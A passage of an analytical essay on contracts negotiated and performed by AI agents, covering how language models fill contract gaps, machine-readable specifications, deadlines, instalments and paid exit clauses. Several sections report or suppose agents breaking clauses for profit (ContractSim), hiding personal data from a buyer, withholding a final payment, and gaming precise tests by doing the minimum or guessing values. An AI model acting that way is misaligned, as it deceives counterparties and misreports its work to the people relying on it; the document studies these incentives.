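Suppose a person takes the same job, under a contract that also pays for each box and doesn't mention vases. She walks around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by saying that the written agreement is only part of her contract, and that society supplies the rest. If she broke the vase, her employer might deduct its cost from her pay or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel ashamed. The employer can predict this when hiring her, and so is willing to rely on such an incomplete contract. The unstated terms protect her as well, because nobody would interpret the contract as requiring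 her to finish the job after the employer had locked her out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that adding a rule against breaking things would solve the problem, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. The worker should perhaps let the vase fall if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients need urgently, but perhaps not if the patients believe the vase is sacred. The machine therefore needs a general ability to predict which actions the community would condemn, and it has to count that condemnation against them, neither of which it needs to do if it only maximises its written reward.

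A box-moving robot lacks both parts. Language models seem to have much of the first, because they have read contracts, judgments and many arguments about how people should behave. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on court cases about fiduciary duty, the obligation to put another person's interests first. A model from 2020 scored 27 per cent, which was worse than guessing, while two later releases scored 73 and 78 per cent.

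Training a language model is still an incomplete contract, though. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, argues that developers derive the training reward from human preferences in a limited set of cases, and that this reward can encourage the wrong behavior in other cases. A model rewarded for helpful answers may learn to give long ones instead. It may also learn a norm in general but fail to apply it in a particular place, for instance by recommending a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol.

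If the vase in the box example belongs to the worker's employer, she serves her employer by avoiding it. In a sale between two agents, the equivalent of the vase belongs to the counterparty, and an agent's own principal may gain if it breaks. The agent therefore needs to recognise the unstated term, understand it as the counterparty does, and act on it even when that costs its principal money. It could easily be able to do the first without the other two.

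### Recognising what a contract leaves out

Arbel and Hoffman measured the first ability by hiding a clause in a real contract and asking readers to work out what it provided. They began with three contracts from lawsuits, including one between a rapper and a booking agency. Readers learned that the rapper had cancelled a show after a fall, and had to decide whether the agency still earned its commission. The hidden clause awarded the commission unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Each question had four answers to choose from, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

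Members of the public chose correctly 55 per cent of the time and lawyers about 59 per cent, while six language models averaged 88.3 per cent, ranging from 70 per cent for GLM 5.1 to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. On a stricter measure, which also required a correct answer about the details of the hidden clause, the models scored 54 per cent and people about 26 per cent. Only 48 lawyers and judges took part, and their lead over the public was not statistically significant.

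The models succeeded partly by drawing on what such contracts usually provide. Given only a contract's title, they still scored 68 per cent, and on two of the three contracts they did no worse than with the full text. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the opposite side, accuracy fell to 60 per cent, partly because the models kept giving the usual answer.

A larger test covered 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026. Accuracy was 87 per cent overall but depended heavily on how ordinary the hidden clause was.

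| Hidden clause | Models' accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| In promissory notes | 98% |
| In employment agreements | 76% |
| In indemnification provisions | 61% |
| Any clause that follows the usual market or legal default | 93.6% |
| Any clause that reverses that default | 59.8% |

The last two figures rest on a language model's judgement of the usual default, so Arbel and Hoffman treat them as suggestive. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a convention. One was a licence that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking.

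These results probably overstate how well models can fill a real gap. The parties had negotiated and written each hidden clause, and such clauses leave traces elsewhere in the contract. The rapper's contract, for example, also said that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. A subject that neither side thought about leaves no such trace. Arbel and Hoffman recognise this limit, and accept that their test cannot cover points on which the parties never agreed, because there is no shared intention to recover. The researchers also told the models exactly which dispute had arisen, whereas an agent at work has to notice for itself that a column of notes raises a legal question.

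### Reading the term as the counterparty does

Two agents can avoid a dispute if they read a gap the same way, even if a judge would read it differently. Shared mistakes therefore do less harm than they seem to, at least when the aim is to avoid disputes. When one of Arbel and Hoffman's models was wrong, others tended to be wrong too (the average correlation between their errors was 0.54), and their wrong answers often matched.

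Models may agree less when each works for a different side. In a further test on 145 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked the same model, in separate sessions, whether one party should win the dispute and whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the verdict depended on whose claim the question was about. The model had no instruction to favour a client, whereas a seller's agent will usually have one.

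The wording of a question can also change how a model interprets a contract. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts, asking in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. Changes as small as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes", or reversing the order of the options, could produce completely different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who had judged the same scenarios. The researchers warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this sensitivity to wording.

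Models can give different answers to the same legal question even when the wording is identical. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models by repeating each of 500 legal questions word for word. The models gave inconsistent answers to 10.6, 43.0 and 50.4 per cent of the questions. All three were inconsistent on 24 questions, about twice as many as chance would predict, so some questions seem inherently prone to inconsistent answers. One of the 24 depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, a standard that reasonable lawyers could apply either way.

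These results seem to conflict with the 88 per cent that Arbel and Hoffman report. Some of the difference is due to newer models, since both of the less favourable studies used systems that are now well out of date. Purushothama and colleagues also read each verdict from the first word of the reply, which left the models no room to reason. But the choice of questions probably matters at least as much. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated the results of an experiment by Jonathan Choi, who had reworded each of five disputed legal questions 2,000 times. By their count, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3 per cent of the rewordings for two questions, and in between 28 and 52 per cent for the two hardest. Individual people varied about as much as the models did. Models are therefore much more dependable on gaps that most traders would fill the same way than on gaps they would dispute.

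There may be no correct way to fill some gaps. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Asking the question that way assumes it has one correct answer. If the two principals understood "cleaned" differently, a confident reply from either agent's model would hide the disagreement until after delivery.

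### Acting on the term when it costs money

None of these tests required a model to give anything up. The closest evidence on the third ability comes from ContractSim, whose agents often broke explicit clauses when doing so was profitable. They would presumably be no stricter about an unwritten term, especially as an agent can conclude that it never owed it. Instructing agents not to violate the contract greatly reduced those breaches, but may not help with unwritten terms, because an agent could deliver the phone numbers and sincerely report that it had complied.

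Knowing the norms is not enough either, because the knowledge is just as useful for evading them. The worker walks around the vase partly because she expects trouble if she breaks it. An agent that can predict what would anger the buyer can also predict that the buyer will never read the notes column. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building in something like a conscience, a penalty for any action that outsiders would judge wrongful, whether or not they find out. Developers who train models to be honest are aiming for something similar, but in ContractSim a commercial instruction often outweighed that training.

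### Writing more, or sharing the defaults

Parties can leave fewer gaps by writing more detailed contracts. Language models draft quickly, so the cost of a lawyer's time matters less than it did, although longer contracts have drawbacks of their own. But cheap drafting has not yet produced fuller contracts, as the missing contingency clauses in ContractSim showed. Longer contracts also still need interpretation. Nay describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each turned simple speed limits into code, and their programs issued noticeably different numbers and types of tickets on the same driving data. A long list can also hurt the buyer, because if a contract specifies twelve tests and privacy isn't among them, the seller can argue more easily that the parties meant to leave it out.

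The alternative is to give both agents the same default rules and the same interpreter. Nay, in *Law Informs Code* (2023), argues that legal standards let people apply shared expectations to situations that nobody specified. A marketplace could publish a short set of such standards, which would have to be fairly general, and apply them to every sale unless the parties opted out. For the interpreter, Arbel and Hoffman propose a "Choice of Model" clause, which names the language model that will be used to interpret any gap, its version and the procedure for querying it. They compare it to existing contracts that adopt a particular dictionary or an industry's standard definitions, though they admit that some courts might not accept it. Because the parties fix the model and the procedure in advance, neither can later choose a model or a wording of the question that favors its side.

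Both agents can also consult the interpreter before they sign. They could ask it about hundreds of possible events and write a clause wherever they dislike the answer. Arbel and Hoffman expect this to remove many accidental gaps. It would also make the remaining gaps harder to judge, since a party's silence might mean that it accepted the interpreter's answer, or that it disliked the answer but didn't want to reopen negotiations. An agent with a lot of computing power could also search for events where the interpreter's answer happens to favour its side, and not mention them.

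A panel of several models would help less than hoped because the models often make the same mistakes. It would still expose some doubtful cases, since in 8 of the 119 contracts no more than three of the six models gave the same answer.

The accuracy figures suggest that an interpreter is good at supplying what contracts of a given type normally provide, but poor at guessing that the parties wanted something unusual. The agents should therefore combine the two approaches, focusing their drafting on the points where their deal departs from the norm and leaving the ordinary points to the shared defaults.

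### The phone numbers in the dataset

Suppose the seller's agent can remove the personal data for 150 dollars while its tools are still set up, but removing it after delivery would cost the buyer 500 dollars.

| Who removes the personal data | Buyer | Seller | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody needs to, because there is none | +400 | +300 | 700 |
| Seller, for 150 dollars | +400 | +150 | 550 |
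| Buyer, for 500 dollars | −100 | +300 | 200 |

If the parties had thought of the job, they would almost certainly have given it to the seller, perhaps at a slightly higher price, because that leaves $350 more to share. But the seller's agent does better by keeping quiet, and the buyer ends up worse off than if it had never signed.

A clause reading "the file must contain no personal data" would have filled this gap, provided the buyer had thought of it and the two sides agreed on what counts as personal. They might disagree about a postcode and a date of birth, which can together identify someone without a name. The clause also would not cover other problems the buyer hadn't foreseen, such as a column of text that the seller had no right to copy.

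An interpreter would have to look at the rest of the deal. If the contract says the buyer will publish the data, the phone numbers clearly don't belong in it. If the buyer runs a call centre, they may be why it bought the data. If the buyer supplied the source files, the seller could reasonably assume the buyer knew what was in them. If the agents had asked before signing, the interpreter could have told them how it would treat each case, and a buyer with an unusual purpose could have written that purpose into the contract.

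A penalty default goes further because it works even when the buyer doesn't think to ask. If the seller is liable for any personal data it fails to disclose, its agent has a reason to search the notes column and mention what it finds. That reason is stronger when the liability is larger or discovery is more likely. If the buyer notices the phone numbers only half the time, the liability must exceed 300 dollars to make it worth spending 150 dollars to remove them.

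## Writing a specification that both agents can be held to

Suppose the two agents in the dataset deal sign a one-sentence contract: "The seller will clean the buyer's customer records and deliver them by Friday for 1,000 dollars." The seller's agent could remove half the duplicates and claim to have cleaned the file. The buyer's agent could find one misspelt street name among thousands of records and refuse to pay. Both positions fit the contract's wording, so neither principal could show that the other was in breach.

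A fuller specification covers six things. Inputs are what the seller receives, such as the source files, and outputs are what it must hand over. Limits restrict how it may do the work, such as which tools it may use. Acceptance criteria are the tests the delivery must pass to meet the specification. Contingency clauses cover events such as unreadable source files, and end conditions determine when the contract is over. Computer scientists wrote terms like these in machine-readable form decades before language models existed.

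### Bids between cooperating computers

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network can share work through a kind of tendering. A computer with a task to hand out becomes its manager and sends an announcement with four slots: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and the deadline for bidding. Idle computers bid on the tasks that suit them best. The manager awards the contract to one or more bidders, which later report their results. In Smith's example, the managers need sensor data to map vehicle traffic. Only computers in the right area that have a sensor may bid, and the award names the sensors the winner must use.

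The announcement and the award cover much of a specification. But Smith designed the protocol for computers working together on one problem, so it has no prices and no penalties. A manager can cancel a contract with one message and owes the contractor nothing for the work already done. If a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again. This makes sense when one owner bears all the costs, but a selfish bidder could bid on everything and complete only the most profitable jobs. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol so that a contractor agrees in advance on what it will pay if it backs out.

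Smith also left the hardest part to the user, who has to work out, for each kind of task, what to write in the message slots that the protocol defines.

### Who owes what to whom

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, added the parties and the debt. He represents a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a condition that discharges the debt and a "context group", the community whose norms apply and which hears disputes. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, builds on this with a conditional form, C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). It means that if the condition comes true, the debtor must bring about the result. The dataset deal needs two of these:

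- C(seller, buyer, the buyer pays, the seller delivers)
- C(buyer, seller, the seller delivers, the buyer pays)

Lecture slides by Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, describe what can happen to a buyer's commitment to pay. Once the seller delivers, the buyer owes payment unconditionally. The buyer then satisfies the commitment by paying, or violates it by never paying. If the seller never delivers and the buyer never pays, the commitment expires. With only these two commitments, each agent can therefore wait for the other to act, and neither is in breach even if the exchange never happens. The contract also needs a deadline, because nobody can show that the buyer will "never" pay until a deadline has passed.

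In his 1999 paper, Singh requires an objective answer to whether a debtor has met a condition, unless the condition refers to somebody's beliefs. He writes that promising to make the sky green differs from promising to make it appear green to the creditor. Anyone with the file can check a seller's promise that it contains no duplicates, but if the seller promises a file that satisfies the buyer, the buyer's agent can declare itself dissatisfied and ask for a discount.

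The same paper treats the rules for getting out of a commitment as no less important than those for satisfying it. A debtor may cancel a commitment if the agreed policy allows it, and a creditor may release the debtor. Either role can pass to someone else. A drafter who works through these operations will notice questions that the single sentence leaves open, such as whether the seller's agent may give the customer records to a subcontractor.

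Most contracts exist only as prose, so somebody has to translate them before software can use this structure. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 150 clauses from real commercial contracts and asked it to identify commitments, prohibitions, authorizations and powers, which let a party change the other obligations, for instance by ending the contract. The model often did well, but it sometimes missed details, invented terms or misread "and" and "or". When a clause only allowed a party to do something, the model often extracted a duty to do it as well. The model is several generations old, so its errors are weak evidence about current systems. Some of the distinctions are hard for anyone, though. Haque and Singh count a clause that lets one company terminate on 60 days' notice as a correctly extracted authorization, although by their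 own definitions a right to terminate is usually a power.

### One document for courts and programs

Grigg's *The Ricardian Contract* keeps the contract in prose and makes parts of it readable by software. He and Gary Howland developed the idea in the 1990s for a payment system called Ricardo, whose users needed to know exactly what a digital bond entitled them to. A Ricardian contract is a text file that people can read like a paper contract and programs can search for named values. The issuer signs it digitally. Anyone can compute its hash, a short code that changes if the document changes, and every payment record includes that hash. If the issuer later rewrites a clause, the new document's hash won't match the one in its customers' records.

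Grigg designed this for one issuer with many customers, but two agents could use it as well. If both keep signed records containing the hash, neither can later produce a version of the contract with a different error limit.

Grigg also explains why he did not reduce the whole contract to data fields. A bond may give its holders special rights if another company takes over the issuer, or if the issuer buys back its own shares. He argues that a single field for "a hostile or friendly takeover" would not survive changes in regulation and litigation, and that no list of such events is likely to be complete. These clauses therefore stay in prose, although prices and dates fit easily into fields. Such contingency clauses matter when something goes wrong, and they are the hardest for a program to apply.

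The hash fixes the wording but not its meaning. If a data field allows errors in 2 per cent of records and the prose requires a file "free of material errors", the parties still need a rule about which one prevails. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, writes that a small vocabulary can be very precise, but only if both sides have adopted the same version of it, while a broad one lets them explain more without guaranteeing that they will agree. In his model, when an offer and an acceptance differ, only their overlap takes effect. If the seller's agent offers to delete exact copies and the buyer's agent accepts "removal of duplicates", the buyer can count only on the deletion of exact copies.

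In 2026, ClawBank and Shodai claimed that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a Ricardian contract, Unchained reports. The agents agreed on scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms for a logo, with a single milestone, and linked the signed document to a program that tracks performance. The account comes from the companies, which both sell services for deals like this one. ClawBank's founder says he gave the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. An agent that succeeds by closing any deal has little reason to argue about whether the logo is good enough, so the transaction shows that the paperwork can work but doesn't test the specification.

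### The seven parts of an Agent Contract

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) starts from a different problem, overspending by agents. It describes a case in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The contract it proposes is mainly a way to keep an agent within a budget, and has seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

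| Part | What it contains | In the dataset deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Inputs the agent accepts | The buyer's source file |
| O | Required form and minimum quality of the output | A cleaned file with named columns |
| S | Skills, meaning the tools and knowledge the agent may use | Database tools, but no email |
| R | Resource limits | 2 million tokens and 50 web searches |
| T | Start time and duration | Monday 09:00, for 104 hours |
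| Φ | Success criteria, each with a weight | Tests for duplicates, accuracy and personal data |
| Ψ | Events that end the contract regardless of success | A budget runs out, time runs out or someone cancels |

Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes and its provider charges for. A contract begins as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated.

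The agent fulfils the contract when Σ wᵢ·1[φᵢ] ≥ θ, meaning that the weights wᵢ of the tests φᵢ it passes add up to at least the threshold θ. Suppose the tests for duplicates and accuracy have weights of 0.4 each, the test for personal data has a weight of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. The seller's agent can then leave every phone number in the file, save its principal 150 dollars and still fulfil the contract. A threshold of 1 would prevent this, but then the agent would fail to fulfil the contract if it failed any test, however trivially. It would be better to make some tests compulsory and use weights only for qualities that the buyer is willing to trade against each other.

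Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. Under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, the pair used 3,461 tokens on average, compared with 34,606 when they had no token budget and up to six rounds. The standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200, which makes token use much easier to predict. But the agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, though a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. The contracted agents also received running updates on their budget, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the limits from the effect of knowing about them.

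In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics in sequence and shared a total budget. The system never allocated more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system can count the tokens in a model call only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit. Report quality varied far less under contract, mostly because the agents without a contract produced one disastrous report.

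The two remaining experiments tested how limits affect results. Agents solved 70 per cent of 50 logic puzzles with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86 per cent with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning. In 24 crisis communication tasks, explicit quality thresholds and round limits cut token use by 23 per cent with no clear change in quality.

These results are useful to someone who runs several agents and pays for all of them, but they don't carry over well to a sale between strangers. Ye and Tan reason that sanctions can't affect an agent that is created for one task and then deleted, so their system halts the agent and records what happened. If the seller has already received 1,000 dollars, it keeps the money when its agent is halted and avoids the 700 dollars of work. The seven parts also contain no price, creditor or remedy. A buyer that pays a fixed price also gains little by limiting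 the seller's tokens, since an agent that reaches the limit may stop with the file half finished.

Even the labels for how a contract ends need more care when the agents have different principals. Ye and Tan describe a contract that breaks its time limit as violated, but their formal rules classify one that runs out of time as expired. This hardly matters inside one company, but a buyer that has paid another company and received nothing by a Friday deadline has a claim if the contract was violated and none if it merely expired.

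### The dataset deal written out

The sentence at the start of this section might become the following specification. The price remains 1,000 dollars.

| Part | Specification | Dispute it removes | Dispute it creates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The source file with a stated hash, containing 50,000 records | Which version of the data the seller had to clean | Who pays if the buyer sent the wrong file |
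| Output | One file with twelve named columns | Whether a different layout is acceptable | Whether the seller may drop records that do not fit |
| Limit | No copy of the data may leave the seller's system, except for delivery to the buyer | Whether the seller may use a subcontractor | Whether a language model hosted elsewhere counts as part of that system |
| Duplicates | No two records share a customer number | How many duplicates are too many | Whether one person with two numbers is a duplicate |
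| Accuracy | A random sample of 100 records contains at most 2 that conflict with the source | Whether one mistake is a breach | Whether an unlucky sample should count |
| Personal data | A named detection program, in a stated version, finds no phone numbers in the notes | Whether the seller had to look for them | Whether a number spelled out in words is a breach |
| Contingency | If more than 5 per cent of source records are unreadable, either side may cancel within a day | Whether the seller must finish an impossible job | Who pays for the work already done |
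| End | The contract ends when the file passes every test, or on Friday at 17:00 UTC | When the obligation ends | What happens to a file that arrives at 16:59 and passes at 17:05 |

The new disputes are narrower because the parties no longer argue about what "clean" means, and one more clause could settle several of them. But a selfish agent can also learn from a precise test exactly how little it has to do. An agent told to remove duplicates might look for people who appear under two customer numbers, whereas an agent told that no two records may share a number can stop once the numbers are unique. It could even pass by giving each copy a new number.

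The accuracy test will sometimes fail a good file and pass a bad one. If 1 per cent of the records are wrong, about 8 per cent of random samples will contain more than two errors, and an honest seller will fail. If 5 per cent are wrong, the file will still pass about 12 per cent of the time. If the seller can submit that same file three times, with a new sample each time, it will pass at least once about 31 per cent of the time. The contract therefore has to limit resubmissions or require the seller to show what it has corrected. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake, but someone would have to pay for checking it.

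### What cheap drafting can do

Drafting all this for a 1,000-dollar sale would once have made no sense, because a lawyer's fee would have exceeded the 700 dollars of value the deal creates. Language models remove most of that cost. In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, Rinehart (2025) considers whether these models will make contracts more complete. He draws on a theory by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who ask why even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases like "best efforts" and "reasonable care".

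They distinguish the cost of writing a contract from the cost of proving a breach afterwards. If a contract recognises ten grades of quality, an eleventh has to be distinguishable from the existing ones, so in Rinehart's explanation the number of distinctions grows with the square of the number of grades. Each added grade also brings less benefit than the last, so even a tiny writing cost makes some vagueness worthwhile. By contrast, the parties pay to prove only what actually happened, so in the theory high costs of proof never make a contract vaguer.

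As a hypothetical example of cheaper drafting, suppose a contract with a single grade of quality wastes 100 dollars because it fits most cases badly. The waste falls with the square of the number of grades, so two grades waste 25 dollars and three waste about 11. The contract also needs one distinction for each pair of grades. If each distinction costs a dollar to write, the parties should stop at four grades. If it costs one cent, they should stop at twelve. Cutting the cost of drafting by a factor of a hundred therefore triples the number of grades but still leaves the contract incomplete.

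*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Shahidi and co-authors, makes a more ambitious argument that AI agents could greatly reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. If so, many small deals that are not worth negotiating today would become worthwhile. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained the existence of firms by the cost of using markets.

One reply is that nobody can list every contingency, however easy each clause becomes to write. Rinehart mentions computational limits. Thirty events that may or may not happen, for example, can combine in more than a billion ways. Most combinations don't need their own clause, but the parties have to know which ones do. Agents may also leave out clauses that they could easily write, as the agents in ContractSim did.

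A more serious reply is that a precise clause is useless if nobody can prove the other side broke it. Rinehart doubts that an agent's logs or its explanations in ordinary language would meet legal standards of proof. The theory allows for proof being difficult, but it doesn't help much when proof is impossible. In the dataset deal, the buyer can check most of the clauses because it holds the delivered file, but it can't check whether the seller kept a copy of the records, since the only trace would be on the seller's own computers. Agents should therefore focus their drafting on results that both sides can inspect, and shouldn't pay much extra for promises about how the work was done.

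American states forbid non-lawyers from drafting contracts for others, and Rinehart suspects that courts would apply this rule to AI agents. Parties may write their own contracts, but it is unsettled whether a company that uses an agent to draft a contract counts as writing its own.

### Work that the tests do not measure

Suppose the source file has gaps, which the seller's agent can fill by looking up each value in the customer's original documents or by guessing. The accuracy test compares the delivered file with the source, so it cannot detect a wrong guess where the source was blank. Suppose also that 400 of the seller's 700 dollars in costs go to work that the tests measure and the other 300 to looking up values. If the agent guesses instead, the file is worth only 900 dollars to the buyer.

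| How the seller fills the gaps | Buyer | Seller | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks up each value | +400 | +300 | 700 |
| Guesses | −100 | +600 | 500 |

A seller that cares only about passing the tests will guess. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask argument also applies to a worker who would do a decent job for a flat fee. In their model, putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another. For example, the seller's principal might set aside 700 dollars for the job and tell its agent to divide the money sensibly. The buyer then offers a 60-dollar bonus if the sample contains no errors, which would take another 200 dollars of checking. The agent takes that money from the lookups, which earn no bonus. The buyer ends up paying 60 dollars more for a file in which two-thirds of the missing values are now guesses.

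Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, can be best when important work is hard to measure. Their conclusion depends on the worker doing some of that work without a specific reward. It is unclear how much unrewarded work AI agents will do, especially since the seller's principal can keep whatever part of the 700 dollars its agent does not spend.

They also suggest separating the tasks. The buyer could hire one agent to remove duplicates, with payment depending on the tests, and another to look up missing values for a flat fee. This is easier with software than with employees, because starting a second agent costs little. It works only if the agents have different principals or separate budgets, since a single seller could still move money from one job to the other. The second agent might also guess the missing values instead of looking them up, since its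 fee is flat.

The buyer may do better by changing the required output so that the neglected work leaves evidence. The specification could require the seller's agent to name the document and page where it found each value. The buyer could then check a few of these references at random. To hide a guess, the agent would have to invent a reference, and the buyer can show that a page doesn't contain a phone number much more easily than it can show that the agent was careless.

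## Deadlines, instalments and the order of performance

The specification for the dataset deal ends the contract on Friday at 17:00, but leaves open who performs first and what happens to a file that arrives at 16:59 and passes its tests at 17:05. If the seller's agent goes silent, the buyer can't tell whether it is still working or has kept the money and stopped. Once a deadline passes, the buyer can treat the silence as a breach and act on it. A deadline also releases money that would otherwise stay locked in a failed deal, and limits how long each side is at risk.

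### Five deadlines and who loses when they pass

A single date can't do all of this. The dataset deal needs at least five deadlines, which might look like this.

| Deadline | In the dataset deal | Who bears the loss if it passes in silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery date, the last moment to hand over the file | Friday 17:00 | The seller, which is in breach whatever it has spent on the work |
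| Inspection window, the buyer's time to test the file and reject it | 24 hours after delivery | The buyer, which must accept defects that it could have found |
| Cure period, the seller's time to repair a rejected file | 24 hours after rejection | The seller, which has no further chance to earn the price |
| Challenge window, the buyer's time to dispute a payment already made | 72 hours after payment | The buyer, which loses the quick route to a refund |
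| Expiry, when locked money goes back to the buyer | Tuesday 17:00 | A seller that has delivered but not yet collected its payment |

A file that arrives at 16:59 is now on time, because the delivery date applies to its arrival and the buyer can run the tests on Saturday. The parties could instead count silence during the inspection window as rejection, but then a buyer could keep the file and avoid paying by doing nothing.

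The order of the deadlines matters as much as their length. If the seller delivers at the last moment, the buyer may reject the file as late as Saturday at 17:00. The seller then has until Sunday to repair it, and the buyer has until Monday to test it again. If the locked money went back to the buyer on Sunday, the seller could meet every deadline and still go unpaid.

### The dataset in four instalments

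Splitting the job into stages reduces how much either side can lose. Suppose the seller delivers the dataset in four equal parts, each worth 350 dollars to the buyer, priced at 250 and costing 175 to produce. The buyer pays for each part after receiving it. The seller's largest loss falls from 700 dollars to 175, because it can stop work as soon as the buyer misses a payment.

After each delivery, the buyer can pay and continue, or keep the 250 dollars and end the relationship. If both sides would honour the rest of the contract, continuing earns the buyer another 100 dollars for each remaining stage.

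| Stage just delivered | Buyer's gain from not paying | Buyer's surplus still to come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250 | 300 |
| 2 | 250 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 100 |
| 4 | 250 | 0 |

After stage two, the buyer gains more by withholding the 250-dollar payment than from the 200 dollars still to come. A seller's agent that foresees this will stop before delivering stage two. But then the buyer has nothing further to gain by paying for stage one, so it withholds that payment too, and the seller never starts.

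The buyer can do better still against a trusting seller by paying for three stages and withholding only the last 250 dollars, which raises its total gain from 400 to 650 dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol typically did this as a customer in ContractSim. A seller that expects this will not deliver stage four, so the buyer has no reason to pay for stage three, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier stage in turn.

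Paying for each stage in advance has the same weakness. The buyer risks 250 dollars at a time instead of 1,000, but the seller can save 175 dollars by taking a payment and doing no work, and it earns only 75 dollars on each later stage. By the second payment, that saving exceeds the 150 dollars the seller would earn from the later stages.

Smaller stages help, but they don't solve the problem on their own. With a hundred stages, each payment is 10 dollars, and only the last three payments are larger than the surplus still to come. Strictly, the deal still unravels backwards from those three. But any outside consequence of not paying that costs the buyer a little more than 10 dollars is enough to secure every payment. With four stages, it must cost more than 250 dollars, and with a single payment after delivery, more than 1,000. If testing and paying for each stage costs 5 dollars, though,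 a hundred stages use up 500 of the 700 dollars that the deal creates.

The argument assumes that both agents know which stage is last. If the end is uncertain, the buyer does better to pay as long as the chance of another stage stays above about 71 per cent. The argument also assumes that withholding payment has no consequences outside the deal, and that a quarter of the dataset is worth a quarter of the whole. If the file is useless until it is complete, a buyer that has paid 750 dollars for three parts badly needs the fourth, and the seller's agent can demand far more than 250 dollars for it. This is the hold-up problem again, and it is why Wyse and colleagues let the agents in their trading game negotiate contracts before anyone moves.

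### Leaving the contract for a price

So far, any failure to deliver has been a breach. But sometimes both sides would benefit if one of them could leave the contract. The seller might receive a much better offer on Wednesday, or the buyer might find the same data elsewhere for 600 dollars.

A contingency clause could cover each of these events, but nobody can list them all. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) adds that if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about whether it happened.

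A leveled commitment contract sets an exit price for each side. Either side may leave at any time, without giving a reason, by paying its price to the other, so nobody has to list in advance the events that would justify leaving or prove that one occurred. Very high exit prices make the contract as rigid as an ordinary one, while exit prices of zero leave both sides uncommitted.

Suppose the seller has an even chance of getting a 2,200-dollar job this week. That job would also cost 700 dollars to do, and the seller has time for only one job. If the seller stays free, it will make 750 dollars on average, so it won't sign a rigid contract for less than 1,450 dollars. The buyer won't pay more than 1,400. With an exit price of 200 dollars, they can agree on the original price of 1,000.

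| Arrangement | Buyer | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No contract, on average | 0 | +750 |
| Rigid contract at 1,000 dollars | +400 | +300 |
| Paid exit, and the bigger job arrives | +200 | +1,300 |
| Paid exit, and it doesn't arrive | +400 | +300 |
| Paid exit, on average | +300 | +800 |

Sandholm and Lesser show more generally, as they had in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, that letting a party pay to leave a contract can make deals possible where no rigid contract would work. This wasn't obvious, because the side that leaves may gain less than the other side loses. For example, if the rival job pays only 1,350 dollars, the seller gains 150 by leaving and the buyer loses 200.

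An agent may also stay in a contract it should leave, hoping the other side will pay to leave first. *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011) gives the formula for a seller that has to decide before the buyer does. The seller leaves only for an outside offer above ρ + q(1 + p)/(1 − p), where ρ is the contract price, q is the exit price and p is the chance that the buyer will leave. With a contract price of 1,000 dollars, an exit price of 200 and a 20 per cent chance that the buyer leaves, the seller needs an offer above 1,300. If the buyer were certain to stay, the seller would leave for anything above 1,200.

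The two sides can negotiate the exit price together with the contract price. In An and Lesser's simulations, which used simple bargaining programs rather than language models, this produced more total benefit than a fixed exit price or one set as a percentage of the contract price. The exit price could also rise as the deadline approaches, because the buyer has less time to find a replacement. Sandholm and Lesser mention this option but analyse only exit prices that don't change over time.

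Letting a party pay to leave a contract is better than holding it to a rigid duty when either side's prospects may change after signing and the possible changes are too many or too private to write into clauses. It works badly when the exit price is far below the harm that leaving causes. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) adds that the penalty clauses may not cover every event, and that a party may find a legal doctrine that lets it avoid the penalty.

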